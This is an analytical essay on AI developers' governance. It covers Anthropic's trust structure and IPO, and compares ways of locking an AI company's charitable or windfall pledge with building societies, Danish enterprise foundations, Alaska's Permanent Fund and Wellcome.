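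The founders and the trustees can also check each other to some extent, because the founders cannot choose most of the directors and the trustees cannot decide general votes. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the arrangement "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". There are also good reasons to let someone amend the trust, since a trust that nobody could change would be dangerous if the trustees became careless or if a badly written rule stopped the company from responding to an emergency.

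The trust may matter more as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as they hold the Class F share, and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. By then, a supermajority against the trustees would have to come from many shareholders, who would be harder to organize than the seven founders.

### Insiders and the last word

Critics mainly complain that the trust is weakest while the founders are at the company, which may be when the most important decisions about AI are made. The founders also helped select the first trustees. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", according to Stokel-Walker. He also found no explicit rule in the prospectus that the board has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

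The trustees' expertise is another concern. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Two of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had worked on the risks of advanced AI. The four serving in October 2026 came mainly from global health, national security, economics and physics. The board's safety and risk committee then consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. These people may judge risk well, but they probably depend on the company's staff for technical advice.

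The trust's control over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

The trust protects the choice of directors but does not make any safety policy permanent. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause development.

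Secrecy made all of this hard to judge. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque four days before Anthropic filed the prospectus. The listing helped because Anthropic had to publish its governance terms to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has not yet had to do the same.

### The share offering

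Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November 2026. The price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors bought 980 million shares, a little over 5 per cent of the company. Anthropic sold 956 million of them, raising about $79 billion before fees, and existing stockholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). The banks managing the sale had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more.

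Trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The shares closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the IPO price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Building societies and OpenAI both said they had to give up an old structure to raise capital. Anthropic raised $79 billion while keeping a trust that elects most of its board, so restricting control of a company does not seem to deter investors. This was easier because the trust takes none of the profits, whereas OpenAI's cap limited what investors could earn, and because investors are used to founders who keep control. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Investors might still have paid more for Anthropic without the trust.

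The pressure on the trust may now grow. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to test the company's unusual structure. Until November, Anthropic's investors were mostly people and companies that had agreed to its terms in private negotiations. Its shares are now priced daily, so if the trustees delay a profitable model, employees and founders could see within hours what the delay has cost them.

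## Which locks could protect an AI developer's pledge

Once a company's shares have a daily price, anyone who would profit from ending its pledge can estimate their gain. Building society members could do the same as soon as a board stated the size of the windfall. If the two situations are alike in other ways, AI developers could copy the defences that worked for mutuals.

### Testing the analogy

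The groups that mattered in a conversion have rough counterparts at an AI developer.

| Building society | AI developer | What they share | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Investors | They gain if the rules change | Investors risked their own money, while members inherited the reserves |
| Managers | Staff, including executives | Their pay rises with the share price | AI staff can threaten to leave for a rival |
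| Carpetbaggers | Late investors | They may join hoping for a change in the rules | Late investors pay the market price |
| Future members | The public | They lose and have no vote | Future members would at least have been customers |
| Regulators | Attorneys general | They can object for people who are absent | The societies' regulator could not judge the price |

Late investors pay far more than a carpetbagger's £100, but a doubtful pledge can give them the same interest in ending it. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and has promised 20 per cent of its value to a charity. If investors are sure the pledge will hold, the other shares are worth $400 billion. If they think it has an even chance of surviving, they will pay $450 billion for those shares. Buyers at that price lose 11 per cent if the pledge survives and gain 11 per cent if it does not. A weak lock therefore gives investors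 a reason to oppose the pledge, while those who expect the lock to hold have already paid less for their shares.

Cook and colleagues concluded that the people who gained from building society conversions were better placed to organize than the borrowers were to resist. The imbalance is greater at an AI company, where those who would gain are a few large investors and several thousand staff, and most of the public does not know the pledge exists.

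The analogy with mutuals is weakest on capital. Building societies took about 150 years to build up reserves of some £16 billion, mostly from their own profits, whereas Anthropic raised $79 billion in a single share sale. Unlike a mutual, an AI developer cannot grow without outside investors, so its lock has to be one they will accept.

An AI developer has also yet to earn most of its surplus, so a lock must account for the possibility that the company never reports the profits it promised to share.

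Unlike the members of a mutual, the people an AI pledge is meant to help have no vote. In 2021, about 52,600 members of the insurer LV= blocked its sale by voting against it. Nobody could block a similar change on humanity's behalf without a legal right to do so. But the public also cannot vote to divide the money among themselves, which is how most of the large building societies lost their reserves.

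### When breaking a pledge pays

Let V be the value of the company. Let s be the share of that value that would go to the people who can end the pledge if they did so. Let C be what ending it would cost them, including legal fees, damages, lost customers and staff who resign in protest. The pledge is at risk when:

s × V > C

The table uses a pledge with s at 20 per cent and C fixed at $10 billion.

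| Company's value (V) | Gain from breaking the pledge (s × V) | Cost (C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $6 billion | $10 billion | The pledge holds |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Break-even |
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion | The pledge fails |

A fixed penalty protects a pledge only while little is at stake, so it fails when the pledge matters most. Some losses from breaking a pledge do grow with the company, since a larger one has more customers to lose. But the company's value rises 33-fold between the first row and the last, and the damage to its reputation is unlikely to grow as much.

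The condition leaves out honesty, and many people keep promises that cost them money. It also treats everyone who could end the pledge as one group, although investors, staff and directors may all have to agree. It still shows two ways to strengthen a lock. The developer can make C grow with V, or reduce s so that the people who decide would receive little or nothing.

### A named recipient and an exit price

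Nationwide's charitable assignment reduces s to zero for every member who signs it. An AI developer could do something similar by giving shares to a named charity before they are worth much. If the charity must also agree to any change in its rights, the payment needed to get its consent rises with the company's value. If a change removed those rights, the charity would lose s × V and the other shareholders would gain the same amount, so no payment could leave both sides better off unless the change also made the company more valuable.

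Requiring a charity's consent protects a pledge only if the charity bargains for itself. OpenAI's nonprofit had to agree to end the profit cap, but most of its directors now also sit on the company's board. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) compares European, British and American law and argues that American rules focus too much on donors' influence over charities. It argues that a charity's board should be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company the charity controls.

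A pledge could also let the company buy its way out at a price fixed in advance. If that price is a percentage of the company's value, it grows in proportion to the amount pledged. A pledge of 20 per cent then holds at any valuation, as long as the exit price is at least 20 per cent of the company's value. Italy's 2016 exit payment for cooperative banks was a fifth of their net assets, so it also rose with the size of the bank. Paying in shares would avoid an argument over what the company is worth.

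The price of cancelling a pledge must rise as steeply as the pledge's value does. OpenAI's charity gave up a claim that grew with the company's success for a fixed 26 per cent share. In the simplest example, this left the charity worse off if the company was worth more than about $135 billion. At $1 trillion, the cap would have reserved 90 per cent of the company for the charity, so the other owners would have gained 64 per cent, or $640 billion, by switching to the fixed share.

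American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that exist only to punish a breach. Lawyers would therefore have to draft the exit price as an option that the company may use, not as a fine.

### Someone who can sue

A right to sue protects a pledge less than it seems to if the court only orders the company to pay what it already owed. Suppose a pledge is worth $200 billion and the recipient has a 50 per cent chance of winning in court. Breaking the pledge then saves the company $100 billion on average. If the company's chance of losing is q, damages would have to be 1/q times the debt to remove that gain, and courts rarely award that much for breach of contract.

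When the charity already holds the shares, the company, rather than the charity, has to go to court, and the odds favour the charity. The company could still shrink the charity's stake by issuing new shares cheaply to insiders, so the charity also needs a right to block share issues below the market price.

Even with a lock, somebody must have the money and the motive to sue. In Denmark, donors can take a charitable foundation to court if it neglects its purpose. Eldar and Ørberg note that donors would usually complain to the public supervisor instead, because suing is expensive. American attorneys general have similar supervisory duties but often few resources.

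A pledge could name several enforcers, but each may have interests of its own. Elon Musk, a major donor to OpenAI, was running a rival AI company when he sued OpenAI. A court would have to judge whether such a plaintiff wants the promise kept or wants to slow a competitor down.

### Alaska's dividend

A windfall clause would begin with small payments, partly to get the firm and the recipient used to them. Small payments can also lead people to defend the arrangement, an idea Alaska has tested for more than forty years.

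Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The constitution allows the state to invest this principal but not to spend it. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings by an ordinary majority, and since 1982 it has used part of them to pay residents a yearly dividend. Jay Hammond, the governor who promoted the dividend, wanted Alaskans to have a personal reason to protect the fund.

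Alaska's constitutional lock on the principal of its Permanent Fund seems to have worked. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for public services, and about 83 per cent said no. No legislature has since persuaded voters to allow spending from the principal, which would take a two-thirds vote in each house and a majority at the polls.

But voters who receive a dividend also want a larger one. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022 each. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete for money in the annual budget like other spending. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full payment and make up for the cuts. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, an election year, and was $1,000 in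 2025.

The dividend gave Alaskans a reason to defend the fund, and the state constitution protected the principal when they asked for more. Without a similar rule, people who received dividends from an AI fund might claim its principal too, as building society members in the 1990s claimed their societies' reserves on top of the interest they earned.

The size of each payment also affects whether people will defend a pledge. A payment of $1,000 a year is worth campaigning for, but the 5 per cent government stake that OpenAI discussed in 2026 might pay each American about $5. A pledge to everyone in the world would probably pay each person even less for many years. Its early payments might create better defenders if they went to a few hundred hospitals or research institutes that would notice losing them. Those institutions would then have their own reasons to ask for more.

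### Companies owned by foundations

The longest relevant record comes from Denmark, where charities called enterprise foundations control some of the country's largest companies. Carlsberg's founder, J.C. Jacobsen, set up the first in 1876. A foundation has no owners and its directors cannot share out its assets, so s is close to zero for the people in charge.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy through its A shares. According to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, these carry ten votes each, against one for the B shares that the public can buy, and the foundation's articles forbid it to sell them. The A shares make up 24 per cent of the company's capital and, on those figures, carry 76 per cent of the votes. With ten votes a share, a foundation could keep a voting majority with a little under 10 per cent of the capital, while ordinary investors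 could own the rest and receive most of the profits.

The foundation has kept this control despite serious temptation to give it up. In the 1990s and 2000s the company was losing ground in diabetes drugs and considered mergers with Bayer, Serono and others. Eldar and Ørberg describe how the foundation refused to give up control unless a sale would clearly leave it much better off. The company instead kept working on GLP-1 medicines, a risky class of drugs that several competitors had abandoned, and these later made it the largest drug company in Europe. One success is weak evidence, because foundations that held on to a declining company tend to be forgotten.

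The foundation also has power in practice. After the two boards disagreed in 2025, the company's chair, vice chair and five other directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company, according to Novo Nordisk. A foundation with about a quarter of the capital could therefore replace most of a board. But one person now chairs both boards, the kind of overlap that worries OpenAI's critics.

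At Carlsberg, by contrast, all five foundation directors used to join the brewer's board automatically, but only two have done so since 2023, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Ownership of Carlsberg A/S* (2024). The foundation's chair, Majken Schultz, says that the Novo dispute confirmed this choice (Kongskov 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). If OpenAI's foundation followed Carlsberg, only two of its eight directors would sit on the company's board.

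A government survey found that 64.4 per cent of Danish foundations paid out nothing in 1982, and that foundations kept 78 per cent of that year's income to build up their finances. A 1984 law tightened the rules, and the supervisor can now order a foundation to make reasonable payments and remove directors who neglect its purpose. In one case described by Eldar and Ørberg, a foundation had received only 6 per cent of its company's surplus and spent half of that on its stated purposes. It argued that the company's investments and charitable gifts justified the low payments, but the supervisor disagreed.

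American law requires private foundations, which usually depend on one donor or a few, to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. Public charities have no such minimum, and OpenAI's nonprofit counted as a public charity before the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation reported $167 billion of assets, so a 5 per cent payout would be about $8.4 billion a year. HistPhil (2025), a blog about the history of philanthropy, noted that the foundation had become, on paper, the wealthiest charity in the United States.

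The Danish record is much better evidence that locks can protect money than that they can protect safety. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a charity owns for income from companies it owns so that the business itself will serve a social purpose. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg are mostly the first kind, and their foundations want them to be profitable. OpenAI was the second kind, although Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring moved it towards the first. The Danish supervisor checks whether a foundation follows the law and its charter but does not second-guess a company's business decisions, so it would be little help if the question were whether to release a dangerous model.

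### What a statute could add

A statute can bind every developer at once, which no private lock can do. If all large AI companies had to give a charity the same stake, none could attract investors by refusing. A statute can also create a public supervisor, which a contract cannot do.

The obstacle to undoing a statutory lock is political, and it may not grow with the value at stake. Britain changed its law in 1986 to let building societies demutualize, and the change met little resistance after the societies' own trade body had asked for reform. AI companies would be at least as well placed to lobby as the societies were. A company can also escape a state law more easily than a national one, by registering in another state.

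A badly designed statute can rule out useful arrangements. Since 2018 American private foundations have been able to own a whole business, under an exception that Congress wrote with the food company Newman's Own in mind. The foundation must hold all the votes, and the business must pay it all its net operating income. The exception avoids pressure from outside investors by excluding them, so it would not suit a company that needs tens of billions of dollars.

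The table compares the designs using the same condition.

| Design | Does it still hold as the company's value grows? | Who could undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim given to a named charity | Yes, if the charity holds shares or a veto | The charity's board | The board may be too close to the company |
| Exit price | Yes, if the price rises as fast as the pledge | The company, by paying | Hard to set in advance |
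| Outside enforcer | Only if damages exceed the original debt | The enforcer, by settling | Little money or motive to sue |
| Early payments | Partly, as the number of defenders grows | Recipients who want more | Demand for larger payments |
| Foundation as owner | Yes, since its directors cannot take the value | The foundation, with a regulator's consent in Denmark | Protects money better than safety |
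| Statute | Not necessarily | The legislature | Most beneficiaries cannot vote |

Pledged money seems best protected when a charity holds ordinary shares in the company, the charity's directors have no role at the company, and a public supervisor can order payments. The charity can collect on its shares without a lawsuit, and the supervisor can act if the charity's directors become too friendly with the company.

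### Whether locks drive investors away

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), the law scholar Gad Weiss sets two tests for any structure of this kind. It must change what the company does, and it must not drive away so much capital and talent that society loses more than it gains. Weiss thinks the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic struggle to pass either test.

Weiss argues that a profit cap removes the very large returns that venture investors need from a few successes to cover the losses from many failures. Staff may also prefer a rival's uncapped shares or ask for higher salaries. Famous companies can impose unusual terms because investors compete to get in, but an ordinary start-up might not raise the money at all. This is a strong argument against requiring every AI start-up to cap profits, but it applies less to the few developers whose profits could become enormous.

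The cost also depends on the form of the lock. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, including the new money, wants to raise $10 billion. Investors would normally receive 10 per cent. If the company had promised a fifth of its value to a charity ahead of shareholders, they would want 12.5 per cent, because each share would be worth only 80 per cent as much. If the charity already owned a fifth of the ordinary shares, investors would still want 10 per cent. The founders and early shareholders would have borne the cost when they gave the shares away. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg both sell shares to the public on these terms.

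Weiss doubts that profit caps change investors' behaviour much. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. Many of these investors want early access to technology or customers for their cloud services, which a cap does not limit. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds that Weiss cites, only 11 per cent put financial returns first. If investors in AI start-ups have similar priorities, caps probably deter them less than critics fear and restrain them less than supporters hope.

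A cap can even give an investor a financial reason to oppose safety measures. In Weiss's example, two people each own half of a company worth $100 million, and one of them cannot receive more than $50 million. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or reducing it to $90 million. The uncapped owner gains $2.5 million on average and supports it. The capped owner would receive either $50 million or $45 million, an average loss of $2.5 million, and so has reason to oppose it. This problem disappears when an owner's stake is worth far less than the cap, but the cap then has no effect on that owner.

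Weiss's main criticism concerns the informal power of investors who pay in stages and can refuse the next payment, cloud suppliers who can withhold computing power, and staff who can leave. The survey *Artificial Intelligence*, in the Harvard Law Review, uses OpenAI's reversal in 2023 as an example of what two economists call "amoral drift", the slow erosion of a company's social purpose under market pressure.

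Even a perfectly public-spirited trustee may give in to an investor's threat. Suppose a product would do 5 units of good for society as it stands, or 15 with a safety feature that takes longer to build. If the main investor threatens to close the company unless it releases the product now, the trustee must choose between 5 units and none, and so releases it. Weiss advises officials to ask whose loss would hurt the company most, because that person or firm may have more control than the trustees.

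This argument is stronger against relying on control than against locks in general. Investors can force trustees to give way on an urgent decision by threatening to withhold money. The threat does not give them shares a charity already owns unless the charity's directors agree to hand them over. Weiss also points out that outsiders usually know less about the technology than the founders do, so independent trustees may judge its risks badly. Selling shares and making grants requires much less technical knowledge.

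### Locks that preserve a mistake

The British drug maker Wellcome shows why a lock should sometimes open. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, owned the company, which made up almost all of the trust's wealth. By the 1980s the company wanted to reinvest its profits, while the charity needed steady income for research. The trust sold its remaining shares to Glaxo in 1995, spread the money across other investments, and is now one of Europe's largest charities. A rule against ever selling would have kept its research funding dependent on one company's drugs.

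The Novo Nordisk Foundation kept its company and the Wellcome Trust sold its own, and both charities became very rich. In each case, the value stayed with the charity whether its directors chose to keep the company or sell it. A lock on value can therefore be strict even when the rules about what the charity owns are flexible.

Danish foundations have this flexibility, but they need outside permission to use it. Novo Nordisk Foundation articles allow the board to give up control in a merger or a share issue if it considers this necessary to keep the business competitive, but only with the consent of the foundation authority. Carlsberg's charter has changed several times:

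| Year | What the Carlsberg Foundation had to hold |
|---|---|
| 1970 | At least 51% of the capital |
| 2000 | The same, but it could accept a smaller, still significant stake in certain mergers or share issues |
| 2007 | More than 25% of the capital and at least 51% of the votes |
| 2013 | At least 51% of the votes |

Carlsberg (2007) announced that the foundation had applied to a state authority for permission to make the 2007 change, which would let the brewer double its share capital. The brewer used the change to buy the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle jointly with Heineken in 2008. By the end of 2020 the foundation held 29 per cent of the capital and 75 per cent of the votes, according to the Carlsberg Foundation. The changes let the company raise money without ending the foundation's control. But each change loosened the rule on capital, and an authority that approves every reasonable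 request could, over several decades, approve the removal of a lock.

An AI developer's pledge could have a similar rule, allowing the company to change it only if a court or an independent body agrees. The reviewer would mainly need to decide whether the change creates new value or only moves existing value to shareholders. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and owes 20 per cent, or $100 billion, to a charity. The directors say that without the pledge they could raise more capital and the company would be worth $700 billion. If they are right, giving the charity any stake between about 14 and 43 per cent would leave both it and the shareholders better off. If they are wrong and the company stays at $500 billion, the charity needs the full 20 per cent to be no worse off.

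The reviewer would therefore have to test the $700 billion figure, as Maryland's insurance commissioner tested the price of CareFirst. It would need independent valuers and access to the company's forecasts, and it would have to publish its reasons. The reviewer should also ask Weiss's questions, because investors or staff may have pressed for the change by threatening to leave. A court is more independent than an agency, but it can act only when someone brings a case, and its judges may know little about AI. A specialist body would know more, though it would probably recruit from the companies it reviewed.
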